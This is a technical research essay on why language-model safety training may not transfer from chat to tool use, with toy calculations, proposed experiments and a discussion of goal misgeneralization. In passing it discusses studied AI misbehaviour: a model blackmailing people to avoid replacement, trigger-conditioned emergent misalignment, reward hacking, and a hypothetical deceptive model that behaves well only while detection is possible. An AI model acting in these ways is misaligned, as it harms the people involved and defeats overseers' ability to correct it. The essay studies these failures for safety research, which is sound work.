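Suppose a model behaves safely on 98% of harmful requests in chat but only 12% with tools, and its rate with tools was also 12% before safety training. In the toy model of fixed prompts, two histories could produce this result. Safety training may have had no effect on behaviour with tools. Alternatively, the data may have included tool examples that repeated the model's starting behaviour, so that training taught it to behave safely only when no tools are available. The transfer ratio is zero in both cases, so even measurements from before and after training cannot distinguish them.

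Starting from a different checkpoint would affect the two models differently. If both had started from one that behaved safely on half of the harmful tool requests, the untouched model would still behave safely on about half. The model with contrast data would again behave safely on 12%, because its training examples show that rate regardless of the checkpoint.

### Changing the prior

Researchers can give the same safety training to two checkpoints with different priors, then compare them in a context the training didn't cover. If the training didn't affect behavior in that context, the checkpoints should still differ there, even though both become equally safe in the trained context. Adding contrast data from the uncovered context should remove the difference.

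The difference disappears only if both models are trained on the same contrast examples. If developers generate the examples from each model's own earlier answers, each model learns to repeat its starting behaviour, and the difference remains despite the gate. A smaller difference also remains if the model depends on a constant cue and was trained without contrast data. In the toy model with one constant cue, raising the starting rate from 12% to 50% raises the rate without the cue from 73% to 88%. A remaining difference is therefore evidence against one kind of gate, but not every kind.

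In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran a closely controlled version of this test. They pretrained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and inserted short first-person reflections, based on a constitution, into about a tenth of the documents. Some models were trained on the reflections from the start of pretraining, one only in the last stage, and others not at all. They then post-trained all the models in the same way, on 300,000 single-turn conversations, a tenth of which were about safety.

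The models that saw reflections from the start chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. The model that saw reflections only in the last stage did not improve on these dilemmas, although it learned from exactly the same tokens. It was, however, at least as resistant to jailbreaks as the models that saw reflections from the start. The effect of a changed prior therefore depends on which behaviour researchers measure.

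Tice and colleagues found less benefit from starting early. After post-training, models trained on documents about aligned AI throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models trained on them only in a short extra stage at the end. The documents described situations close to the test questions, which may be why the short stage worked nearly as well.

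Post-training can also hide a changed prior. In Minder and colleagues' main experiments, the post-training answers expressed the same persona as the reflections. The benefits shrank when the researchers used the source datasets' original answers instead. So if a better prior makes no difference to the final model, post-training may have failed to connect the assistant to it. The new prior may itself depend on a cue, because the reflections always followed a special token that introduces the assistant, and the model saw this token again in conversations. Running the dilemmas without the token would help test this.

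Documents meant to change a model's prior can also train the model to be safe in the context being tested. Kutasov and colleagues reduced this risk by not targeting blackmail in their stories. They also used models whose pretraining had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the pretraining data could not have included it.

### Swapping one cue at a time

In a cue swap, researchers add or remove one feature of the context and keep the request, the permitted actions and the scoring the same. This needs no new training. If the model has learned a gate, one particular feature should make a large difference to the model's behavior. If it has a coverage gap, no single surface feature should matter much, because adding the feature doesn't supply the missing training.

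Researchers can also restore several cues in turn. In the toy model with five constant cues, each restored cue adds 1 to the log-odds of safe behaviour. If a single cue gates the behaviour, the rate of safe behaviour stays at 12% until that cue is restored, then jumps to 98%.

| Number of cues restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five constant cues | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |
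| One-cue gate, its cue restored third | 12% | 12% | 12% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| One-cue gate, average over all orders | 12% | 29% | 46% | 64% | 81% | 98% |

A gradual curve suggests that safe behaviour depends on how familiar the context is overall, rather than on any single feature. A jump suggests that the model learned to behave safely only under a particular condition, because one small change to the context accounts for nearly all of the difference in behaviour.

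Neither a gradual curve nor a jump proves either explanation. As the last row shows, a gate produces a gradual curve if researchers restore the cues in different orders and average the results. A gate could also produce one by responding to several cues together. If researchers always take the model's single most likely answer, the first row becomes a jump from never safe to always safe when the log-odds pass zero, which could be mistaken for a gate. A feature can also cause a jump without any gate if it changes what the model can do, as tool definitions do.

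*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a swap of this kind. The model receives the same prompts, policies and system instructions for a fund-transfer task, once with executable tools and once without. Using a single task keeps other differences small. But without tools the model can't transfer anything, so the researchers can score only what it writes, and the measure of safety changes along with the cue.

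A better comparison would keep the harmful tool out of both conditions, add only harmless tools, such as a calculator, to one, and score written refusals in both. If refusals fell sharply when a calculator was added, the drop could not be explained by the model having a new way to comply.

Tests with real tools also need legitimate requests as controls, because models differ in how readily they use tools. Cartagena and Teixeira found that under a neutral prompt, DeepSeek V3.2 made no tool calls in 7% of interactions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made none in 74%. A cue that makes a model stop using tools for everything will also reduce forbidden calls, but this isn't evidence that the cue switches on a safe way of choosing between calls.

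A cue may also have affected the model before safety training. Researchers can subtract this earlier effect with

G = [ f₁(with cue) − f₁(without) ] − [ f₀(with cue) − f₀(without) ]

where f₀ and f₁ are the log-odds of safe behaviour before and after training. Suppose the cue originally raised the safe rate from 12% to 27%, a difference of 1, and afterwards raises it from 73% to 98%, a difference of 3. Training then added 2 to the cue's effect. If G is near zero, the model already depended on the cue and training merely made it safer overall. The name swap that Kutasov and colleagues ran on Claude Sonnet 4 lacks the earlier measurement, so nobody can compute G for it.

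A control model trained on similar data without the behaviour in question can also help show whether the prompt alone causes that behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code gave almost no harmful answers, whether or not the questions had an educational framing. The framing alone therefore didn't cause the harmful answers from models trained on insecure code.

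Researchers also need to repeat the training, because whether a model learns a condition can depend on chance. Of the ten models that Dubiński and colleagues inoculated against the Hitler persona, four never showed it without a system prompt, three showed it in at most 1% of answers, and the suppression failed in one.

### Constant and random features

Researchers can test whether training readily ties safe behaviour to an arbitrary feature. They train two copies of a model on the same safety data, but add an irrelevant sentence to every prompt for one copy. If that copy becomes less safe when the sentence is removed, training made its behaviour depend on the sentence. A lack of training on the task can't explain the drop, because both copies were trained on the same tasks.

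Such a result shows what training can do but doesn't establish what caused an earlier failure. The test can also miss a real dependence on constant cues. If the data already contain five constant cues, a new sentence added as the sixth receives only one-seventh of the rise in log-odds in the toy model. Removing that sentence then lowers the safe rate from 98% to 96%, and removing all six cues gives 24% instead of 27%. An experimenter might conclude from the small effects that constant cues hardly matter, even though most of the learned behaviour depends on them.

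The best-known examples of this test are the seven setups in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, where irrelevant prompts had mixed effects. None involved training a model to refuse harmful requests.

In some setups, Riché and Warncke wanted to keep a trait that was closely linked to the one they wanted to suppress, so they repeated two setups with an added habit of citing sources. In the medical version, inoculation prompts made this habit more common instead of less, possibly because broad misalignment interferes with it. A harmless added trait is therefore not always an independent measure of how training generalises.

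Researchers can also test whether safe behaviour depends on surface features by randomising those features in the training data. They keep every request and answer but vary the system prompt, layout and wording around them. If safe behaviour depended on those features, it should now transfer to more contexts. If the model never learned to handle the tasks in the uncovered context, it should remain unsafe there.

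However, more varied prompts may also widen coverage by resembling the uncovered context more closely. To separate the two effects, researchers could add unused tool definitions to half of one model's safety examples, and equally long passages of irrelevant text to half of another's. Both models would have more varied data, but only the first model's data would lose the correlation between safe behaviour and the absence of tools. Neither model would get practice in choosing safe tool calls, since the tools are useless for the requests.

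Knowing what to randomise can also be hard. Zhao and colleagues point out that a context can build up over several turns, or come from a document or the way a user frames a request, as well as from a fixed system prompt. If every safety example presents harm as a direct request from a stranger, varying the system prompt leaves that framing constant.

### Removing contrast data

If contrast data taught the gate, training without them should weaken it. In the toy model with one cue, removing these examples, which repeat the starting behaviour, raises the rate of safe behaviour without the cue from 12% to 73%. If the context was never covered and had no contrast data, there are no relevant examples to remove. Researchers should replace the removed examples with unrelated ones to keep the amount of training the same.

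In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) applied this test to harmful behaviour. He fine-tuned three instruction-trained models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on bad advice. Every harmful prompt ended with an instruction to put the answer between start and end tags, and every harmful answer used the tags. He also trained some models on benign medical examples without the tags. The table gives the range of misalignment across the three models on general questions.

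| Training data | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | 0.0–1.0% | 12.2–22.8% |
| Bad medical advice and benign examples | 0.2–0.5% | 11.8–21.8% |
| Risky financial advice only | 6.25–16.25% | 21.25–40.0% |
| Dangerous sports advice only | 1.25–2.5% | 8.75–26.25% |

The medical results show that misalignment can be confined to the trigger without contrast data in the same fine-tuning. They can't establish Saxena's stronger conclusion that mixing benign and harmful data plays no role in confining it, because misalignment without the trigger was already close to zero and could hardly fall further. The financial data would have been more informative, since misalignment there spread well beyond the trigger.

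The near-zero rates without the trigger are also weaker evidence of a gate than they seem. If training with a constant trigger raises a model's rate of misaligned answers from 0.1% to 20%, and half of that rise in log-odds carries over to prompts without the trigger, the rate there is still only about 1.6%. Assuming the same starting rate, the largest financial rates, 16.25% without the trigger and 40% with it in Qwen2.5-14B, imply that about four fifths of the rise carried over. Much of the apparent containment in medicine could therefore come from how rarely the original models gave harmful answers.

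This low starting rate also matters because the models were already instruction-trained. Saxena describes them as never having seen benign behaviour, but earlier training had taught them to answer ordinary questions well, and they may have kept doing so without the trigger. Running the same fine-tuning on base models would reduce the influence of that earlier training, though they are harder to test with chat questions.

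Saxena also rephrased the trigger. In Qwen2.5-14B, the original instruction produced 21.8% misalignment, a close paraphrase 11.2% and a vaguer one 10.0%. In another version, the training prompts asked for answers beginning "it looks like a duck". That trigger produced 17.5% misalignment, and "it quacks like a duck" produced 23.8%. Saxena infers that the models responded to meaning rather than wording. However, the paraphrases still named the tags and the variations still mentioned a duck, so shared words could also explain the results. A stronger test would include a paraphrase that shares no words with the trigger and an unrelated instruction that contains the same words.

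### Training longer and falling below the start

Researchers can also train the model further in the covered context and measure its safety in the uncovered one. If the contexts overlap slightly, safety in the uncovered context should rise slowly and then level off, because the updates shrink once the model is almost always safe in chat. A constant cue produces a similar plateau. Contrast data can instead make safety rise at first and then return to its old level, as the harmful behaviour did in the calculation for mixed data. Researchers can see this rise and fall only if they test several checkpoints during training.

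A plateau may also mean that the extra examples taught the model little. Making examples harder within the covered context can help more than adding easy ones. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model misbehaved more often when a system prompt told it to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. Adding this prompt before well-behaved responses in training reduced misalignment more than training without it. This fits the overlap calculation, where an example has more effect if the model is likely to fail on it. But such prompts also cover a new kind of instruction, so the result doesn't come from longer training alone.

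After fine-tuning, the model is sometimes less safe in a given context than its starting checkpoint was. If training had simply not covered that context, the safe rate there should stay the same, so a drop is evidence against a pure coverage gap. In the toy model, contrast data that show the opposite behaviour lower the safe rate from 12% to 2%.

A fall in aligned behaviour doesn't by itself show that the model learned a condition. In Tice and colleagues' model trained with documents about aligned AI, post-training raised the rate of misaligned choices from 9% to 13.2%, though the rate stayed at 9% with a system prompt asking for good behaviour. They attribute the rise to a difference in subject between their documents and the safety examples. But the post-training also included about two million conversations on other subjects, which could have weakened the documents' effect even if the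 model's behaviour didn't depend on cues.

The right control is therefore a model that receives the same training without the safety examples. Shen's agents trained on task reward alone serve as this control. Comparing the penalised agent with the starting model instead would have missed most of the penalty's effect on resource allocation. When both agents had wider permissions on the new allocation tasks, the penalised agent's average work score was 0.646, compared with 0.572 for the agent trained on task reward alone, so the penalty didn't simply make the agent passive.

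### Patching activations at the cue

If researchers have a model's weights, they can look for the gate by running the same request with and without the suspected cue, then copying the internal activations at the cue's position from the safe run into the other. If a gate depends on the cue, this should make the other run safer. If the problem is a coverage gap, it should have little effect, because the model never learned to choose tool calls safely and the chat activations don't contain that skill.

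Zhao and colleagues used patching to change the model while keeping the prompt the same, which helps locate what training changed. To find out whether a cue controls the behaviour, they would need to keep the fine-tuned model and change the prompt. Doing both would help distinguish a gate that training created from one that the original model already had.

The effect of replacing activations depends on the position and layer. A model passes information from the system prompt to later tokens as it processes the text, so replacing activations at the cue in a late layer may have no effect even if the cue controls the behaviour. The two prompts should also have the same number of tokens, which is difficult when one contains long tool definitions. Researchers could replace the cue with neutral text of the same length.

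Patching can appear to restore safe behaviour even without a gate, because the copied activations may carry a general tendency to refuse or the unusual combination of activations may disrupt the model's ability to act. Researchers should therefore also copy activations from an unrelated passage of the same length, and test the patched model on harmless requests. The evidence for a gate is strongest if patching restores safe behaviour, leaves harmless tool use intact, and works much better at the cue than elsewhere.

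### Running the tests together

Researchers have tried most of these tests, but usually on different models and often on behaviour other than safety.

| Test | Safe behaviour | Harmful or neutral behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prior | Kutasov, Tice, Minder and their colleagues | Li and colleagues, cheese preferences |
| Swap a cue | Rodríguez and colleagues, eight models with and without tools | Dubiński and colleagues, GPT models |
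| Add an irrelevant constant cue | None known | Riché and Warncke, seven setups |
| Randomise surface features | Kutasov and colleagues, tools and system prompts together | Riché and Warncke, rephrased prompts |
| Remove contrast data | None known | Saxena, three open models |
| Train longer in the covered context | Kutasov and colleagues, scaled-down post-training | Riché and Warncke, different amounts of data |
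| Compare with the starting checkpoint | Tice and colleagues; Shen | Dubiński and colleagues |
| Patch activations at the cue | None known | Zhao and colleagues, goblins and reward hacking |

No published study appears to have both changed the prior and swapped training cues on the same safety-trained models. Tice and colleagues came close by testing models with different priors, with and without a system prompt asking for good behaviour. But that prompt was an instruction, not a surface feature that had been constant in the safety data.

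Zhao and colleagues' two-stage experiments are closer in structure, since the first stage changed the starting checkpoint and the researchers swapped prompts after the second stage. But the behaviours they studied were not refusals, and the first stage changed both the model's starting behaviour and how it responded to the prompts.

A full experiment could use a small open model and a harmless stand-in for safety, such as declining to open invented records without an approval ticket. Every chat example that teaches the rule has the same sentence in its system prompt. Three choices then vary independently:

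- The starting checkpoint behaves safely 12% of the time, or 50% after training on documents about careful record-keeping.
- Four details of layout, such as a greeting and a date line, are constant in all examples or vary at random.
- The data include no contrast examples, or they include requests without the system-prompt sentence where the answers are safe 12% of the time.

This gives eight kinds of model. Researchers must use identical contrast examples for both checkpoints and should train each kind of model several times. The table gives the toy model's predictions for safe behaviour in chat. Where two figures appear, the first is for the ordinary checkpoint and the second for the one with the better prior.

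| Training data | No cues | Four details only | Sentence only | All five cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed details, no contrast | 27%, 66% | 95%, 97% | 50%, 79% | 98% |
| Random details, no contrast | 73%, 88% | 73%, 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Fixed details, contrast | 12%, 40% | 12% | 98%, over 99% | 98% |
| Random details, contrast | 12% | 12% | 98% | 98% |

All eight models look equally safe when every cue is present. For the ordinary checkpoint with fixed details, removing only the sentence lowers the rate to 95% without contrast data and to 12% with them. Removing all the cues at once would lower it to 27% and 12% respectively, a much smaller difference. Randomising the details helps when there are no contrast data, but it doesn't remove a learned dependence on the sentence.

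The better prior makes models trained without contrast data safer whenever the sentence is missing. Contrast data usually cancel this benefit, but the 40% result is an exception. That model's contrast examples always included the four details, so a prompt without those details also falls outside the contrast data, and part of the benefit returns. The same model can therefore have a gate in one context and a coverage gap in another.

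The researchers would then give each model the same requests, along with a tool that opens the records. They would repeat the test with and without the sentence and the four details. The next table shows the results to expect from different causes of failure with tools.

| Cause | Better prior | Sentence restored | Details randomised in training | Contrast data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | Safer | Little change | Little change | No change |
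| Many constant cues | Safer | Small improvement | Safer | No change |
| Gate from contrast data | No change | Jump to the chat rate | No change | Safer |
| Gap and gate together | No change while the gate is closed | Jump that stops below the chat rate | No change | Closer to the prior |
| Rule that is harder to apply with tools | Slightly safer | Little change | Little change | No change |

The second column assumes that the contrast examples cover the tool context. For the mixed case, suppose restoring the sentence raises safe behaviour from 12% to 98% in chat but only from 12% to 50% with tools. The increase suggests a condition learned in training, and the remaining 48-point difference between chat and tools suggests either a coverage gap or a harder rule. To tell which, researchers could keep the sentence in place and add safe examples from more and more tool tasks. Safe behaviour should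 improve quickly across similar tasks if the problem is a simple gap, whereas a harder rule should keep causing errors on new ones.

The toy model's exact percentages will not hold in a real network, where cues can interact and training can change how the model represents them. The models trained on contrast data therefore also serve as a check on the method, because their training rewards a gate that depends on a known cue. If swapping the sentence and patching its activations show no gate in these models, the same tests can't rule one out in a model whose training history is unknown.

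## What the difference means for goal misgeneralization

A model that refuses a harmful request in chat but carries it out with tools can still read records and write emails competently, so its skills have transferred to the new context without its safe behaviour. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns the actions that earn the most reward, researchers call a similar failure goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations although its training signal was correct. They developed the idea on small game-playing agents that start from random weights. Language models have already learned a great deal when safety training begins, so it is less clear that the idea applies to both coverage gaps and learned gates.

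### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

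They define goal misgeneralization as low reward in a new environment because the agent still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. To make this precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over reward functions R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over fixed policies d

A path can be explained as an attempt to earn some reward or as the output of a policy that need not pursue anything, and η sets the prior weights of the two explanations. A policy misgeneralizes if its test reward is low and the reward-seeking explanation is more probable on average. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of over 99.9% that a path to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent. For a policy that got lost, the probability was about 7%. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this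 definition has no formal threshold for low reward.

Public discussion of goal misgeneralization goes back to at least 2016 and focused on mesa-optimization, in which a model learns an internal search process that may have its own objective. Langosco and colleagues first used the term "objective robustness failure", then adopted the present name from Shah, Varma and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). That paper extends the definition to any learning system and doesn't require an internal representation of a goal. The model must be capable of the intended goal in the test setting, but its behaviour there must fit some other goal instead. A model counts as capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a new prompt or brief fine-tuning, makes it do the task well.

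Researchers later found ways to correct the CoinRun agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved it by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, and Shah and colleagues also found that more varied training prevented the failure. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalized to the correct goal after it continued learning in the test levels without reward information.

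### Goals that fit the same training

The coin, the wall behind it and the right-hand side of the level were always together in training, so an agent could earn full reward by pursuing any of them. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the same ambiguity from the viewpoint of an observer who tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. Let K(E, π) be the set of reward functions for which the observed policy π is optimal in environment E. After n environments, the rewards that remain possible are

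K(E₁, π₁) ∩ K(E₂, π₂) ∩ … ∩ K(Eₙ, πₙ)

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each does not change behaviour. The rest, which Amin and Singh call experimental unidentifiability, arises when different rewards explain all the behaviour observed so far but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. For example, an agent that always walks to x might also value y, which lies on the way. The observer can test this by moving a wall so that the shortest path to x no longer passes y.

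A developer has the reverse problem of knowing the intended goal but not which goal the agent will learn. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call training ambiguous between an intended goal U and another goal U′ if both have the same optimal policies in every training distribution:

Opt(U, σ) = Opt(U′, σ) for every σ in S

The theorem applies when pursuing U′ somewhere outside S gives very poor results by the standard of U. In that case, a training method that could produce any agent fully capable on S could produce one that pursues U′ outside S. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens, which depends on which goals training favours among those that fit.

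If every safety example contains a cue z, then "be safe" and "be safe when z is present" require the same behaviour throughout training. In a coverage gap, the safety data don't determine what the model does without z, so it behaves as it did before safety training. In a gate, the model has learned the conditional rule from training. The two models may respond identically to every prompt, so the behavioural definition of goal misgeneralization treats them alike.

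When a cue is constant throughout training, training does not favour a rule that depends on it, but contrast data, in which the cue varies, can. Whether learning such a rule counts as goal misgeneralization depends on the model's behaviour in the contrast examples. If the model correctly completes harmless tasks with tools, the training signal is correct, and refusing only without tools is an unintended goal that happens to fit the data. If the model complies with harmful requests, training has directly rewarded the wrong behaviour. The definition of goal misgeneralization excludes such faults in the training signal.

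### Whether a coverage gap counts

One of Shah and colleagues' examples supports counting coverage gaps as goal misgeneralization. OpenAI had fine-tuned InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it still gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that the model had seen few harmful questions in fine-tuning, so the goal of giving informative answers fitted its training. They call this only a possible example, because OpenAI had told raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answer. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that ratings on such questions were noisy. Their doubt is therefore about whether the feedback was correct, and they do not treat the lack of harmful questions as a reason to exclude the case.

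Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) go further in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* and say that incomplete coverage creates a proxy goal. A proxy goal leads to similar behaviour to the intended goal in training, but very different behaviour in some new situations.

The capability condition doesn't rule out the best-known coverage gap either. A small set of chat advice was enough to make Claude Sonnet 4 behave well in most honeypot runs, and a safety prompt alone reduced forbidden tool calls in all six of Cartagena and Teixeira's models. A model that still chose unsafe calls after such help might lack the necessary skill, which would make its failure one of capability.

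The main argument against counting coverage gaps as goal misgeneralization is that they fail a condition Langosco and colleagues consider necessary. The wrong goal must be correlated with the intended one during training, because the agent earned high reward while pursuing it. In CoinRun, running right met this condition in every training level. If Kutasov and colleagues are right that Claude's blackmail came from pretraining, safety training never rewarded it. A goal such as being harmless in chat and acting like a fictional AI elsewhere would fit the training data, but a similar goal could be constructed for any behaviour in an uncovered context, so the condition would exclude nothing. The word "misgeneralization" also suggests that something learned in training carried over in the wrong way, whereas in a pure coverage gap nothing carried over.

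Counting pretraining as part of training doesn't resolve the disagreement. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction of text, and a model that adds blackmail when continuing a story about a scheming AI may be predicting accurately. The training signal was correct for prediction but did not specify safe conduct.

InstructGPT's case is different, because fine-tuning itself rewarded informative answers and the model then gave them where it shouldn't have. If the feedback was correct, this is goal misgeneralization under either definition. When a model keeps an older behaviour that fine-tuning didn't affect, only the broader behavioural definition applies. That definition is more useful for judging danger, since competent blackmail does the same harm whatever its origin. But developers also need to know which stage of training the behaviour came from in order to choose a remedy.

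### Agents with and without a past

Early work on goal misgeneralization didn't need to separate gaps in training coverage from conditions learned in training, because a CoinRun agent has no pretraining prior. We would expect it to move aimlessly in any situation where training hadn't changed its behaviour. Similarly, when Shah and colleagues turned another agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. So if an agent trained from scratch competently pursues the wrong goal, that is good evidence that it learned the goal in training. The same behaviour is much weaker evidence in a language model, because a pretrained model can already behave competently in a wide range of contexts.

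Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 12 small agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, then trained copies of them to reach a second object, which gave 96 two-stage agents. When these agents later had to choose between two objects, they still favoured features of their first goal, even features that the second goal lacked.

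Brown and Young model an object's value as the sum of weights for its features. If all features are equally easy to learn and training runs to completion, each stage changes the weights w approximately to

w + [ (v − φ · w) / ‖φ‖² ] · φ

where φ has a 1 for each feature of the current goal and a 0 for every other feature, and v is the value at which training stops. Take v = 4 and weights that start at zero. Training on a red ring gives red and ring a weight of 2 each. If the next goal is a red cross, its colour already makes it worth 2, so training adds only 1 each to red and cross. The red cross is now worth 4, but the red ring is worth 5. Given both, the agent would choose its old goal about 73% of the time, although it succeeds at everything the second stage asks of it.

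The old preference survives because the second stage contained no rings, much as a coverage gap preserves behaviour from earlier training. The comparison is limited because the first stage directly rewarded a goal, which pretraining doesn't do. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, and a version of their model that ignored the order of the stages predicted the agents' choices almost as well.

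### What varying the contexts can rule out

Developers can reduce the ambiguity by varying the training contexts, but only for the features they vary. Let z₁ be the absence of tools and z₂ a short system prompt, and suppose all the initial safety training examples have both features. The table shows which rules fit the data as developers add more examples. In every column except the last, all the examples show safe behaviour.

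| Rule | Both cues constant | Only z₁ varied | Each cue removed separately | Also removed together | Unsafe examples without z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | fits | fits | fits | fits | ruled out |
| Safe if z₁ is present | fits | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out | fits |
| Safe if z₂ is present | fits | fits | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |
| Safe if both are present | fits | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out | fits |
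| Safe if either is present | fits | fits | fits | ruled out | ruled out |

Adding tools to some safety examples eliminates the rule that depends on z₁ alone, but not the one that depends on z₂. Even if some examples lack z₁ and others lack z₂, the model could still become unsafe when both are missing, as they often are when an agent has tools and a long system prompt. In the last column, examples with z₂ but without z₁ show unsafe behaviour. Every rule that fits these data depends on z₁, so training on them for longer can't produce a model that is always safe.

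The number of possible rules grows very quickly with the number of cues. There are 2ᵏ combinations of k cues, and if the safe examples cover m of them, 2^(2ᵏ − m) rules still fit. With ten cues, covering 1,000 of the 1,024 combinations would still leave almost 17 million rules. But most of these rules are complicated, and training is unlikely to produce them. That may be why placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels helped the CoinRun agent so much.

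Amin and Singh's main theorem shows that an observer can recover a reward over d states to within an error ε from a number of environments proportional to log(d/ε). For 1,024 states and an error of 0.01, their method needs about 27 environments: 10 to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 to place the others between them. But their observer sees what the agent would do in every state of each environment and can make any state lead to any other, whereas developers of language models see behaviour only on the prompts they try. The theorem also assumes that reward depends only on the state, so any cue that affects the goal has to be part of the state, and each cue doubles the number of states.

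When the observer could only rearrange the walls of a maze, one environment was not enough: the best method using a single maze had an error of more than 5 on a scale where the highest reward was 10. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) continues this approach, using several tasks to resolve the ambiguity with the aim of generalizing to new ones.

Situations that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy may also be too rare in training to matter. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider training in which these make up a share α of all situations and the total reward is scaled between 0 and 1. If training stops within ε of the best possible average reward and α is no larger than ε, it may produce an agent that pursues the proxy in every situation. For example, if 1% of safety examples include tools and training stops within 2% of the best average reward, a model could fail on every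 example with tools and still meet that threshold.

The proposed alternative is to train the agent in the situations where it has the most regret, the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward it earned. In a maze where a mouse usually finds cheese in one corner, an adversary moves the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to look for it. If training comes within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the agent also comes within ε of the best average reward after deployment. In experiments, existing regret-based methods misgeneralized less than ordinary training, but they did not always find the ideal policy. The guarantee covers only situations that the adversary can create and the reward can score correctly. Applying it to a language model would require searching over tools, prompts and personas, and reliably judging each action.

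### Further training, clean tests and remedies

Adding chat examples with the same cues as before can change which rule the model favours, but it does not eliminate any of the rules that fit the training data. Adding examples of safe behaviour from a context where the model fails does eliminate some of them. If these examples weaken a learned condition that limits when the model refuses, refusals should improve across many tasks, but if they fill a gap in training coverage, the improvement should spread only to similar tasks.

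Safe test results are also weaker evidence against a coverage gap than against a learned condition, if the tests remove the right cue. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a gate, so that it is safe 98% of the time with a cue and 12% of the time without it, and that otherwise it is safe 98% of the time everywhere. A thousand safe answers with the cue present leave the chance of a gate at 10%, but three safe answers without the cue reduce it to about 0.02%. A coverage gap has no single cue to remove, so three safe answers on one tool task would be evidence mainly about similar tasks.

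Developers cannot add the missing examples for some cues. Friedl and colleagues describe a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the model may learn either to report the truth or to predict what the engineer would believe. The two goals lead to different answers only on code whose faults the engineer can't detect, and nobody can supply reliable labels for that code. Shah and colleagues discuss a hypothetical deceptive model that behaves well as long as misbehaving might get it shut down. Its cue would be the possibility of detection, which is hard to remove from a test.

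Wider coverage can help with either cause. A better prior helps most where the data leave behaviour undetermined, and breaking correlations helps against gates. Shah and colleagues also suggest training several models and asking a human whenever they disagree. Disagreement could reveal a constant cue if different training runs come to rely on it to different degrees. This method would probably miss a gate learned from contrast data, because every model would learn the same one. It could also miss a coverage gap if all the models started from the same checkpoint and so fell back on the same behaviour. Using checkpoints with different priors would make disagreement more likely.

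### Goals and behaviour in language models

The word "goal" may seem to add nothing to "behaviour" when the system is a language model. A list of how often the model behaves safely in each context describes non-transfer without the word, and Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't require a goal inside the model. In one case they describe, they gave DeepMind's language model Gopher ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables in an arithmetic expression. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" They say the model's goal is to ask the user at least one question before answering, but "habit" would describe this just as well.

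The word "goal" is useful when it helps predict what a system will do in new situations. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent and used the scores to predict choices between pairs they had held out. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice for about 90% of these pairs, although nothing in training had required the agents to have consistent preferences. A list of the observed choices would not have predicted the held-out ones.

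The distinction also affects which remedies are safe. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans with a model of its environment. Making that model more accurate should help if its errors are causing the agent to fail, but it may make an agent with the wrong goal pursue that goal more effectively. Similarly, better tool skills would help a language model that calls the wrong function by mistake, but could increase the danger from one that blackmails people.

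Even a simple agent may not have one clear goal. Langosco and colleagues let a CoinRun agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The part of the agent that estimates future reward gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, but the part that chooses actions kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times. A language model with a learned gate may be even harder to describe by a single goal, since "be safe when no tools are present" could describe just a safe behaviour and a switch.

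Researchers could test whether a model's behaviour is well described as pursuing a goal by changing the available means while keeping the end the same. In the blackmail scenario, they could remove the employee's affair but leave the model another improper way to prevent its replacement, such as altering the schedule. A model that is trying to stay in operation should often use it. If the model was only continuing a familiar story about blackmail, misbehaviour should become much rarer.
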